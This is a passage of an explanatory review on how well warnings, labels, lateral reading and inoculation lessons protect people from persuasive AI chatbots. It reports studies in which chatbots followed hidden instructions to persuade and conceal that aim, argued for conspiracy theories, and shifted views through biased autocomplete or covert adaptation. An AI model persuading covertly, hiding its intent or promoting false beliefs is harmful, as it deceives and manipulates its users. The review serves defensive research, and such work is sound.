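Three successes in a row would therefore be strong evidence from a neutral source, but they are very weak evidence from a persuader who looked for successes. Checking individual claims can't reveal how the chatbot chose its examples.

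Source checking can help a little. If the resident learns that a developer runs the chatbot, she has reason to suspect that it is leaving something out. But she still won't know what is missing, and she might dismiss a sound argument because of who runs the chatbot.

Looking for better coverage is more useful, provided that the resident looks for coverage of the whole question. She could search for a review of every city that has tried the reform, which would show that it succeeded in three out of ten. She would learn more from this one search than from checking each of the chatbot's examples, and it would usually take less time. However, this works only if a good review exists and she recognises it.

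Lessons in source checking could teach people to look for what an accurate article has omitted, but the existing trials offer little evidence that people would do this. Most of the tests in those trials asked about a false story, a misleading picture or a source with a hidden interest. A student could do well on all of these without looking for omissions.

### Checking one AI with another

A second chatbot could check 25 claims in roughly the time it takes the resident to paste in the conversation. She could also ask it for the best evidence on the other side, which would address selective truth more directly than checking each claim. In *An AI-Powered Lateral-Reading Tool for Assessing Online Information Credibility*, Wang, Wang and Chen (2025) propose a tool that gathers outside information automatically, because lateral reading by hand takes so much mental effort.

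Chatbots may also handle topics prone to false stories better than search engines do. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They wrote questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. This matters because people who leave a chat to search the web may read those summaries first.

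The test measured the quality of the answers, not how readers interpreted them. Its questions were also about known falsehoods, so it does not show how well chatbots would detect a one-sided selection of facts about local housing.

Yazan and colleagues found a similar advantage for AI in participants' behaviour. Participants who consulted more AI sources, such as another chatbot or an AI summary, gave more correct answers, while visits to ordinary websites made no clear difference. But participants chose where to look, so this is only a correlation. The researchers also picked questions with confusing search results and used the most common misleading answer as the chatbot's error, which put ordinary searching at a disadvantage.

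People who consulted a second AI did clearly better when the first chatbot had been right, but not significantly better when it had been wrong. The second AI thus seems to have helped people accept good answers more than it helped them catch bad ones, and the resident needs to catch bad ones.

How independent the second AI has to be depends on where the slant comes from. If somebody gave the first chatbot a hidden instruction, the same model could serve as a check in a separate app that lacks it. If the company trained the slant into the model, the user needs a model from another company. Even then, the two models may share some mistakes, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

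### What happens to people's own skill

Relying on an AI checker may also stop people from learning to judge for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each with a headline and a picture, were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot that could search the web and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

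Checking with the chatbot improved accuracy on the items people discussed by about 21 percentage points on average. When people started with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations. But the researchers had beforehand removed the items that the AI misjudged, so participants could nearly always trust it. The experiment does not show what happens when an equally persuasive checker is wrong.

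After the conversations, people's unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3 percentage points lower in the fourth week than in the first session. Almost all of the drop was on fake items, which people increasingly accepted as real. Rani and colleagues suggest that AI help may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation.

Their results are better evidence that people failed to improve than that they lost a skill. At the start of each session, before any help from the AI, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, and the interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. People who had lost the skill should have done clearly worse at this point in the session as well. The larger fall came at the end of a 40-minute session, when people may have been tired or still used to having the AI's help.

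The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so the later fake items may simply have been harder. Of the 105 people who started, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks.

The way the AI helps could make a difference. When it asked guiding questions, people tended to be less accurate during the conversation but more accurate on the fake items they later judged alone (*r* = 0.29). This result could be due to chance, because the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies and it was only just significant. It would be worth testing by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that asks questions, one that gives answers, or no chatbot.

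## Warnings and lessons about AI persuasion itself

Checking every claim in a chat could take the resident longer than the chat. A warning that the chatbot may be trying to persuade her takes seconds to read, and it applies to one-sided truths as well as falsehoods. Researchers have also tried short lessons on how AI persuades. They have directly tested warnings and at least one such lesson, but not lateral reading, on people who then talked to a persuasive chatbot.

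### Why knowing a speaker's intent can create resistance

The usual explanation is the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. In this model, people learn over time how others try to influence them, and they use this knowledge when they recognise an attempt. For example, a shopper who hears that only two coats are left may take this as useful information, but if she recognises it as a sales tactic, she starts to wonder why the seller is hurrying her.

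A notice should therefore matter only if it tells people something new. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) point out that disclosure adds little when the persuasive purpose is already obvious. Few people need to be told that a campaign leaflet is trying to persuade them, but the resident thinks she is asking a neutral assistant, so a notice could tell her something she doesn't know.

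Psychologists were studying *forewarning*, which means telling people about an appeal before they hear it, well before 1994. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined this research in two meta-analyses. Warned people who then heard the appeal tended to resist it and strengthen their existing view. Their views also tended to strengthen before the appeal if the topic mattered to them and had immediate consequences. But on topics they cared less about, a warning moved people towards the speaker's position before they heard any argument. Wood and Quinn suggest that a warning can threaten people's self-image as well as their attitudes, and that agreeing early may spare them the embarrassment of giving in later.

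Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, propose that people who fear deception mostly contest the message, while those who are reluctant to change mostly defend their existing views. If a warning makes the resident contest the chatbot's claims about rents, she may find errors. If it only makes her think of reasons to like her quiet street, she will resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

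### A warning of 57 words

Orchinik and Rand ran the largest test of such warnings, a pair of experiments with 3,208 Americans in all. Their four-sentence general warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that they make honest mistakes but can also have motives other than accuracy. It also said that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. The researchers randomly chose which participants saw the warning before the conversation.

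In the housing experiment, with 1,992 people, GPT-4.1 used either facts or emotional appeals. Participants then answered four questions on housing policy and chose whether $100 should go to a charity that opposes gentrification or one that promotes zoning reform. The warning reduced the AI's influence by an average of 1.81 points across all five answers (interval 0.74 to 2.89).

In the other experiment, 1,216 people talked to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as whether murderers should receive the death penalty. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance (*p* = .053). Another group also learned which answer the AI was instructed to argue for, and their attitudes changed 3.50 points less than those of the group with no warning.

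Naming the AI's goal therefore added about a quarter of a point, which chance could easily explain (*p* = .86). The experiment could have missed a benefit of a few points, since the interval for each warning was nearly seven points wide. But people may not need to be told the goal, because it soon becomes obvious when a model argues for one side in every reply.

Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Trust in generative AI as a whole was 0.83 points out of 100 lower in the warned groups than in the unwarned groups, a difference that was not significant. People seem to have applied the warning to the conversation in front of them rather than to AI in general.

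### Why the same warning removes a half or a quarter

Orchinik and Rand also pooled the results in points, and the two answers seem to conflict. The warnings removed 2.06 points, while the average change without a warning was 8.42 points:

2.06 ÷ 8.42 ≈ 24%

Averaging the percentages for each topic can give a very different result from calculating one percentage from the topic averages. This can happen when a warning reduces persuasion by exactly 2 points on each of two topics, but people moved much further on one than on the other.

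| Invented example | Change without warning | Change with warning | Reduction in points | Reduction in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 80% |
| Topic B | 13.5 | 11.5 | 2 | 15% |
| Average | 8 | 6 | 2 | 47% |

The warning removed 2 points from an average of 8, or a quarter. Averaging the two percentages instead gives nearly a half, because a small change in points is a large percentage change for topic A.

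This example counts both topics equally, whereas a meta-analysis gives more weight to precise estimates. Unequal weights can open a similar gap even if the warning halves attitude change everywhere. Suppose it lowers the change from 4 points to 2 in one experiment and from 12 to 6 in another. The average change without a warning is 8 points. If the first experiment's reduction counts nine times as much as the second's, the pooled reduction is

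(9 × 2 + 1 × 6) ÷ 10 = 2.4 points

That is only 30% of 8, although the warning removed half the change in both experiments.

Giving the housing experiment nine times the weight of the Grok experiment is realistic. The interval for the warning's effect was about three times as wide in the Grok experiment, and a result's weight falls with the square of that width. The pooled reduction of 2.06 points is therefore much closer to the housing result (1.81) than to the Grok results (3.23 and 3.50). The average of 8.42 probably weights the topics more evenly, because a random-effects analysis does so when results differ widely, and the interval around this average is wide (0.50 to 16.34).

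Unequal weighting is therefore the more likely of the two explanations. Percentages are very imprecise for topics on which people barely moved, so a topic like A would have received little weight in the pooled percentage.

The 48% figure may still be somewhat too high. The Grok experiment had only about 27 people per topic in each group. If an unwarned group happens to move unusually far, the warning looks more effective and the percentage also looks more precise, so chance results that favor the warning get extra weight. The housing experiment had about 500 people per group, so this is much less of a problem there.

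Change without a warning is also an imperfect measure of persuasion. Suppose the resident's usual rating of denser housing is 38, but she hurriedly marks 30. If she marks 38 a few minutes later, the experiment would count the 8 points as persuasion even if she hadn't changed her mind. Such errors do not cancel out, because the AI pushed people with low ratings up and people with high ratings down, and people who first answered carelessly tend to move in the same directions when they answer again.

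*Just the Facts* shows how large this drift can be: believers in a conspiracy theory rated it 1.4 points lower after chatting with an AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. If drift accounted for 1.4 of the 8.42 points in the experiments on warnings, the 2.06-point reduction would be 29% of the remaining persuasion rather than 24%.

This doesn't undermine the comparison between warned and unwarned people, since both groups should drift equally. It affects only the percentage, which requires a measure of how much the AI persuaded people in the first place. A group that talked to the AI about something else would have provided that measure.

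### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr largely avoids the problem of drift. They randomly assigned 1,500 British adults a position on one of 60 policies, regardless of their existing views. The average starting view was about 50, so upward and downward corrections should roughly cancel out. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model, and everyone knew it represented a campaign for the policy.

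The conversation moved people 12.6 points when they received no further notice. Before the chat, another group saw a card that stated the chatbot's purpose and quoted its instructions, including the order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. A banner shown throughout the chat also said that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion. This group moved only 6.3 points.

This supports the estimate that a notice can remove about half of an AI's influence, though the researchers had picked policies on which AI persuades well. The estimated influence also fell on all 60 policies.

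People who saw the instructions said they had looked harder for flaws and argued more in their heads, but they were not significantly angrier. These results fit the idea that fear of deception leads people to contest a message. However, people answered these questions after giving their final opinion, so they may have been explaining that opinion to themselves after the fact.

The card combined the chatbot's goal, its methods and the order to hide them, so nobody knows which of the three produced the card's effect. The order to hide them may have mattered a good deal, since participants already knew they were talking to a campaign.

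The resident is unlikely to see such a card. Whoever gave her chatbot a hidden instruction would have to publish the card, and could publish a misleading one instead. The general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested is more useful to her, because a school, a library or a browser could provide it without knowing anything about her chatbot.

### Labels that say only that it is AI

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure users know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group only the EU's label for AI-generated content. This group moved 13.1 points, slightly more than people with no label, and the experiment ruled out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

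One reason is that people didn't need the label to know they were talking to a chatbot. In every group, at least 98% said afterwards that they had been talking to one.

That can't be the whole explanation, because labels also failed in an experiment where most people did not already know that an AI had written the message. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy such as paying college athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. Only 31% of those without a label guessed that an AI was the author.

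The messages moved people 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label (interval −1.73 to 1.96). The vast majority believed the label they saw. The label identified who had written the message but gave people no reason to suspect the author's motives, and the word "expert" may have reassured them. Gallegos and colleagues note that their results reflect attitudes to AI in 2024.

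Some studies have found that AI labels reduce persuasion. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), a review, describes research in which an AI label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human.

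People can rate a chatbot as less persuasive without becoming better at resisting it. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot secretly adapted to people's bodily signals, and the researchers told them halfway through the session. People then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their attitudes shifted about as much as before. The disclosure always came at the same point, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the lower ratings.

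### Persuasion that a warning may not stop

In *Just the Facts*, researchers told some believers in conspiracy theories that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 among people who expected a neutral AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study's analysis makes it unlikely that the warning removed more than half of the AI's effect, but it may well have removed a quarter.

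A warning did no better when the AI influenced people by suggesting text as they wrote. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues. The AI's autocomplete suggestions favoured one side, and the attitudes of people who used it shifted towards that side. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, explaining the bias to participants before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift. The paper's lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci, was surprised because such warnings had helped against misinformation.

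One possible reason is that a person who accepts a suggestion isn't arguing with anyone, and the suggested words become part of her own case. A warning that helps the resident in a conversation about zoning might therefore do little when she asks the same AI to help draft a letter to the city council.

### Playing the part of a model

A lesson can go further than a warning by explaining how AI becomes persuasive. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a 15-minute tutorial in which people play a language model in training. They first predict the next word in example texts, some of which contain gender stereotypes or manipulation. Next, they learn to answer questions by imitating sample answers, which includes producing persuasive messages about losing weight. Finally, they choose between acceptable replies to earn a reward, and see how models use emotional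 appeals and personal details to persuade.

Researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to this tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked with one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. One asked for donations to Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means without giving a cause, and the third was a hotel booking assistant that promoted certain hotels. The researchers counted persuasion as successful if the person agreed to pay or chose a promoted hotel.

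The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, interval 0.35 to 0.96, *p* = .045). That doesn't mean that 42% fewer people gave in. Among those who had watched the video, 32.4% agreed to pay the chatbot that had no cause. If the overall odds ratio applied there, then

odds without the tutorial = 0.324 ÷ 0.676 ≈ 0.48

odds with the tutorial = 0.58 × 0.48 ≈ 0.28

share persuaded = 0.28 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 22%

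The share would fall from about 32% to 22%, or by roughly a third.

The result only just reached significance, and a few different decisions could have changed that. Participants also knew the payments were imaginary. The figure cannot be compared directly with attitude change on political issues, because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found no correlation between an AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour.

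It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. Players rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for the others. But people with higher scores were no harder to persuade (*p* = .72). Trust in AI could not explain the effect either, because it fell by a similar amount in both groups.

The literacy questionnaire may be a poor measure. It asked people how capable they thought they were, and the American college students who said they often read laterally hardly ever did so on a test. Alternatively, the tutorial may have worked as a long warning, since players had just seen several examples of manipulation. Comparing the tutorial with the 57-word warning would help settle this. If the warning worked equally well, the tutorial would be worth the extra time only if its effect lasted longer.

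### Practising against a chatbot

In *conversational inoculation*, people practise refuting misleading claims with a chatbot. Szabó, Yang and colleagues built a system for this called MindFort, described in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (2026). Its chatbot states a misconception, for example that brushing your teeth daily harms the enamel, and asks the user to disprove it. When one participant asked for sources, the chatbot declined and suggested what to search for instead.

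The analysis covered 61 people, who each took four lessons on different topics, three about health and one about protecting nature. In one lesson they talked to the chatbot, in another they read an essay supporting the truth, in a third they wrote their own refutations, and in the fourth they had no preparation. After each lesson, they read a convincing essay full of misinformation and rated how certain they were of the true claim on a 15-point scale.

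The essay lowered people's certainty by 0.5 points after the chatbot, 1.6 after writing, 1.8 after reading and 2.2 with no preparation. Evidence for the chatbot's benefit depends on the choice of analysis. The difference between the chatbot and no preparation was significant in a direct comparison (*p* = .001), but a test of all four conditions together was not significant (*p* = .09). In a model that allowed for differences between people and topics, the chatbot's advantage was only 0.32 points (*p* = .39).

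The result also depends on where the measurement starts. Between the start and end of the lesson, people who had only read the supporting essay lost 0.54 points on average, while those who had talked to the chatbot lost 1.35, though this difference was not significant.

The misleading essay also used the same four misconceptions that people had just practised refuting, and it could not respond to objections. The resident's chatbot will respond to hers, and it will make claims she has never practised refuting. Practising with a chatbot that argues back should in principle prepare people for this better than a lesson about websites, but MindFort has not yet been tested against a persuasive AI.

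Its chatbot may also have been too helpful to be a convincing opponent. One participant noticed that it seemed to change its position. Szabó and colleagues suggest using two chatbots, one to attack the user's belief and the other to help defend it.

### Whether any of this becomes a habit

All of these experiments tested people within minutes of preparing them.

| Study | Preparation | When the test came |
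|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | General warning, sometimes with the AI's goal | Right after the warning |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Card with the chatbot's instructions | Right after the card, with a banner on screen throughout |
| Fan and colleagues | 15-minute tutorial | Same session, after a questionnaire |
| Szabó and colleagues | Short conversation with a chatbot | Same session, after one question |

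The experiments with warnings show how people behave when they have just been reminded to be careful. The banner used by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for example, did not require people to remember anything. The experiments don't test whether the resident would remember the warning next month, or think of it when a chatbot she likes starts to discuss zoning.

LLMimic is more like a lesson whose effect could last, because it gives people an understanding of AI that they might apply later. Fan and colleagues call for longer studies to test whether it does. Szabó and colleagues expect inoculation to work better after a delay, once people have absorbed the material, but the inoculation against misinformation that Maertens and colleagues tested weakened within days.

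No published study seems to have prepared people for AI persuasion and then tested them on a persuasive chatbot days or weeks later, and none has tested a full course. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) argues that people need to experience AI's failures, for example by relying on an invented citation and facing the consequences. Students in Komissarov's courses seemed to become more discriminating about when to trust AI, but this is his informal observation as their teacher. He leaves open whether a short lesson could achieve the same.

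A delayed test would be fairly simple. Researchers could warn some people a month before a persuasive conversation, others just before it, and others not at all. The conversation would have to arise during ordinary chatbot use, so that the test did not remind people of the warning. The everyday chatbot platform that Velez and colleagues built would suit this well.

Even if people forget a warning, showing it before every conversation could still help. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that users may get used to such notices, and their participants saw only one warning. A general warning would also appear before millions of conversations that involve no attempt at persuasion, which gives people a good reason to stop reading it.

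## Telling good arguments from bad versus distrusting everything

A warning that halves the influence of a slanted chatbot might also halve the influence of an accurate one. If the resident believes something false about housing, an accurate chatbot could correct her, and distrusting it would leave her worse off. Researchers can use signal detection theory to test whether a lesson has made people better at telling good arguments from bad or only harder to convince.

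### Sensitivity and threshold

A radar operator who reports every faint blip as a plane catches more planes but also causes more false alarms. In judgements about news, *sensitivity*, also called discernment, is how well a person separates true from false. The *response threshold* is how readily the person says "false".

Suppose a reader judges 100 true and 100 false items before and after a lesson.

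| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True items believed | 80 | 60 |
| False items believed | 40 | 20 |
| False items rejected | 60 | 80 |
| Correct judgements out of 200 | 140 | 140 |

A study that tested only false items would report a clear success, because the reader now rejects 80 of them instead of 60. But she also believes 20 fewer true items, so she makes as many mistakes as before. Researchers usually write sensitivity as *d*′ (a different quantity from the effect size *d*):

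*d*′ = *z*(share of true items believed) − *z*(share of false items believed)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Her *d*′ is 1.09 both before the lesson (0.84 + 0.25) and after it (0.25 + 0.84), so only her threshold has moved.

Comparing the two shares directly is less reliable. A very trusting reader with the same sensitivity would believe about 97 of the true items and 78 of the false ones, a gap of 19. If she became as cautious as the first reader was before the lesson, her gap would grow to 40 even though her sensitivity had not improved.

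The best threshold depends on how much of what people see is false. If 95 of every 100 items were true, the reader in the table would judge 79 correctly before the lesson and only 61 after it. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) points out that most people see more true news than false, so a lesson that spreads suspicion could do harm overall.

### Do inoculation games improve discernment?

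*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 42 studies of inoculation, but only 12 reported how well people distinguished credible from misleading information.

The dispute centres on *Bad News*, a game in which players pose as producers of fake news. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) had 1,216 visitors to the game's website rate the reliability of nine social media posts before and after playing. Their ratings fell by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale for the seven misleading posts (*d* = 0.37) and by 0.17 points for the two real news posts (*d* = 0.10). In points, trust in real news fell about half as much as trust in misinformation.

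The gap between the ratings of real and misleading posts widened slightly (*d* = 0.10), which Roozenbeek and colleagues count as better discernment. Seabrooke and colleagues summarise a signal detection analysis of the same data, which found almost no change in sensitivity, the ability to tell real posts from misleading ones (*d* = 0.02), and a clear shift towards saying "false" (*d* = 0.37). The experiment used only two real posts and had no control group, so it was poorly suited to settling whether people had become more discerning or just more distrustful.

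*How Effective Are Gamified Inoculation Interventions?* (2023), by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, reanalysed several experiments on *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. When the true and false items were comparable, players judged more of both to be false but did not get better at telling them apart.

One study of 1,002 Indian adults stood out for its gain in sensitivity (*d* = 0.45). Everyone rated the same set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the gain may have occurred because the second set was easier. To test this, Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants but swapped the two sets for about half of them. Neither sensitivity (*d* = 0.04) nor suspicion increased significantly.

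The order of the headlines cannot fully explain the earlier result, because the 74 people who saw them in the original order did not improve either. The new study was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.30 but could have missed a much smaller one, and each test again had only two true headlines.

Defenders of inoculation have replied with far more data. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found inoculation games and videos both improved people's ability to tell reliable information from misinformation, without making them more suspicious in general.

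The psychologist Tom Stafford writes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that this analysis made him more confident that inoculation works. But he points out that all the data came from the research group's own studies. If those studies share a flaw, such as false posts that are unrealistically easy to recognise, pooling their data will not remove it.

Independent tests of *Bad News* have been less favourable. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) found that Canadian undergraduates became more suspicious after playing, with little if any gain in sensitivity. Seabrooke and colleagues cite a similar result from *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* (Maertens, Götz and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include the game's creators.

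Inoculation in general may therefore improve discernment a little, but the case for this game is weak. One likely reason is that players practise spotting misinformation but get hardly any practice at recognising good reporting. Adding exercises with feedback improved sensitivity in an experiment with 2,558 people, but only by *d* = 0.06.

### AI that corrects and AI that misleads

People lose nothing by ignoring a misleading post, but they may miss a good correction if they ignore a chatbot. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) gave the first demonstration of how much people could miss. They had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their belief with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's own reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect persisted two months later.

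Most of the drop in belief seems to have come from good evidence. In *Just the Facts*, a follow-up, belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in ordinary conversations but by only 3.8 when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning. In a second experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, 23% of the people who had leaned towards their theory ended up leaning against it.

The same technique can also spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. The paper is a revised version of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, with more recent models added.

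| Model | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

About nine in ten of the theories were false, so if people were good at telling sound arguments from misleading ones, the AI should have persuaded them much less when it argued for a theory than when it argued against one. With GPT-4o, this happened only when the researchers told the model to be accurate, partly because it then often refused to promote the theory or argued against it. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory without being told to be accurate, and belief fell by 14 points even when the researchers told the model to increase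 it.

People's impressions of the AI did not help them either. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as somewhat stronger than the arguments against (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8), and they thought the AI was about equally unbiased whichever side it argued.

People showed some signs of discernment. The unrestricted model moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, but only 7% when it argued for one. People also seemed more careful about what they would say in public. After conversations against a theory, the share who would post against it online rose by 22 percentage points, while conversations in favour had little effect on what people would post.

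Participants who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions. Low trust thus seems to make people harder to persuade overall, which protects them from false arguments but also makes them less responsive to true ones.

Even people who had just been misled remained open to correction. When a second conversation rebutted the unrestricted model's false claims, belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. Someone who had learned to dismiss all AI might have avoided the original mistake, but she would be harder to correct if she got the false belief from another source.

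### What a warning does to helpful persuasion

*Just the Facts* contains the most direct test. The AI kept an estimated 84% of its usual effect (interval 49% to 125%) after believers read that it would try to change their minds. It was about as persuasive as usual when the researchers instead presented the conversation as a debate.

By comparison, the warnings that Orchinik and Rand tested reduced the AI's influence on political views to about 52% of what it was without them (interval 40% to 63%). The two intervals overlap, so these results don't establish that warnings stop misleading arguments and let sound ones through.

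The warnings also differed in content. Orchinik and Rand told people that AI can be inaccurate, biased and manipulative. The believers were told only the AI's goal, and the same instructions described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental". A warning that gave them a reason to doubt its evidence might have reduced the benefit more.

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the notice about political bias seems to have had such a drawback, but it appealed to party loyalty, which a general warning about AI does not.

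Orchinik and Rand's results don't show whether people got better at telling good arguments from bad or just became more distrustful, because most of the political questions they used have reasonable arguments on both sides. People who changed their views less may have resisted manipulation or ignored a good point. Their general trust in AI hardly changed, but this doesn't show how they treated sound arguments in the conversation they had been warned about. The LLMimic tutorial has a similar problem, since one of the chatbots it was meant to help people resist asked for donations to Save the Children. Fan and colleagues call for lessons that help people tell malicious persuasion from prosocial persuasion.

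### A fair test of discernment

A good trial would measure resistance to misleading arguments and openness to sound ones in the same people. Each participant would have several conversations with an AI, which would argue for a well-supported conclusion in half of them and a false one in the other half. The invented results below show why both halves matter.

| Preparation | Attitude change when the AI is right | Attitude change when the AI is wrong | Difference |
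|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| A lesson that spreads suspicion | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| A lesson that improves discernment | 12 | 4 | 8 |

The first lesson also halves the benefit of talking to an accurate AI. A trial that used only a misleading AI would not show this, and the two lessons would look almost equally good, with attitude changes of 5 and 4 points.

Researchers should also have the AI argue for a given claim with some participants and against it with others. Otherwise, any difference in results might arise because the true claims are more familiar or easier to defend. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, a 2025 trial, offers a useful precedent for judging success. It tested people on both fake and real images, and under its hypotheses, lessons had to improve detection of the fakes without making people doubt the real ones.

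*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* provides much of the method for questions with a known answer. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser always argued for the right answer in some groups and for the wrong one in others. When participants learned after each conversation whether they had been right, they came to trust helpful AI 67% of the time and unhelpful AI 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

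A trial of a lesson should therefore withhold the answers until the end, because feedback could teach participants which AI to trust, making it hard to see any effect of the lesson. The same result suggests that the lesson itself should include plenty of feedback. Outside a classroom, the resident will rarely find out whether a chatbot's argument about zoning was sound.

Good and bad advice can also come from the same chatbot. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested a tool that alerts users to manipulation. Each participant saw 28 AI messages, ten of which contained a scripted manipulative tactic, and the researchers measured how often people chose the option the AI was steering them towards. A discernment trial could put sound recommendations in some of the other 18 messages and count how often people followed them too.

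Lessons are harder to test on housing policy because its questions have no agreed correct answers. Researchers could assemble a balanced set of evidence and have a control group read all of it, while other participants talked to an AI that used only the evidence for one side. A lesson would count as successful if it brought those participants' views closer to the control group's, whichever side the AI had taken. This would test whether people can resist evidence that is true but one-sided, which a quiz about true and false claims cannot do.

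Such a trial would have to be large. *Just the Facts* compared warned and unwarned believers, 465 people in all, and could reliably detect a loss only if it was about 5.8 points or more, which is 53% of the AI's effect. Because the number of people needed rises with the square of the precision, detecting a loss of a quarter of the effect, or 2.7 points, would take about (5.8 ÷ 2.7)² ≈ 4.6 times as many, or more than 2,000 people. Having several conversations with each person would reduce that number, but the trial could still miss a one-tenth drop in helpful persuasion caused by the lesson.

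## Whether individual skill can offset a large gap in persuasive ability

A simple model multiplies the four steps between a lesson and its effect on people's views:

remaining influence = *P* × (1 − *c* × *r* × *u* × *k*)

Here *P* is how far AI would move people without any protection, *c* is the share of people who have had training, and *r* is the share of those who retain the habit. Uptake, *u*, is the share of conversations in which they use it, and *k* is the proportion of the influence that it then removes. With *c* = 0.39, *r* = 0.5, *u* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.48, the reduction is

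0.39 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.48 ≈ 0.047

Influence falls by about 5%, which would shrink the average attitude change among unwarned people in Orchinik and Rand's experiments from 8.42 points to about 8.0.

These inputs are illustrative, and only *c* comes from a survey. The value of *r* is a guess between the results of two follow-ups. The Swedish one found no visible habit after three months, while in Bihar most of the benefit seemed to last for four months. An uptake of one half is probably too high, since about half of people clicked a checking button placed right in front of them. Nobody has measured *k* for a checking habit, so its value comes from a warning that people read just before a conversation.

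| Case | *c* | *r* | *u* | *k* | Influence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 5% |
| Habit half as effective | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 2% |
| Few people taught | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 1% |
| Everyone taught | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 12% |
| Everyone taught, nobody forgets | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 24% |
| Everyone also uses the habit every time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 48% |

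With the starting values, the average effect comes entirely from the roughly one conversation in ten in which the habit operates, where it removes nearly half of the influence.

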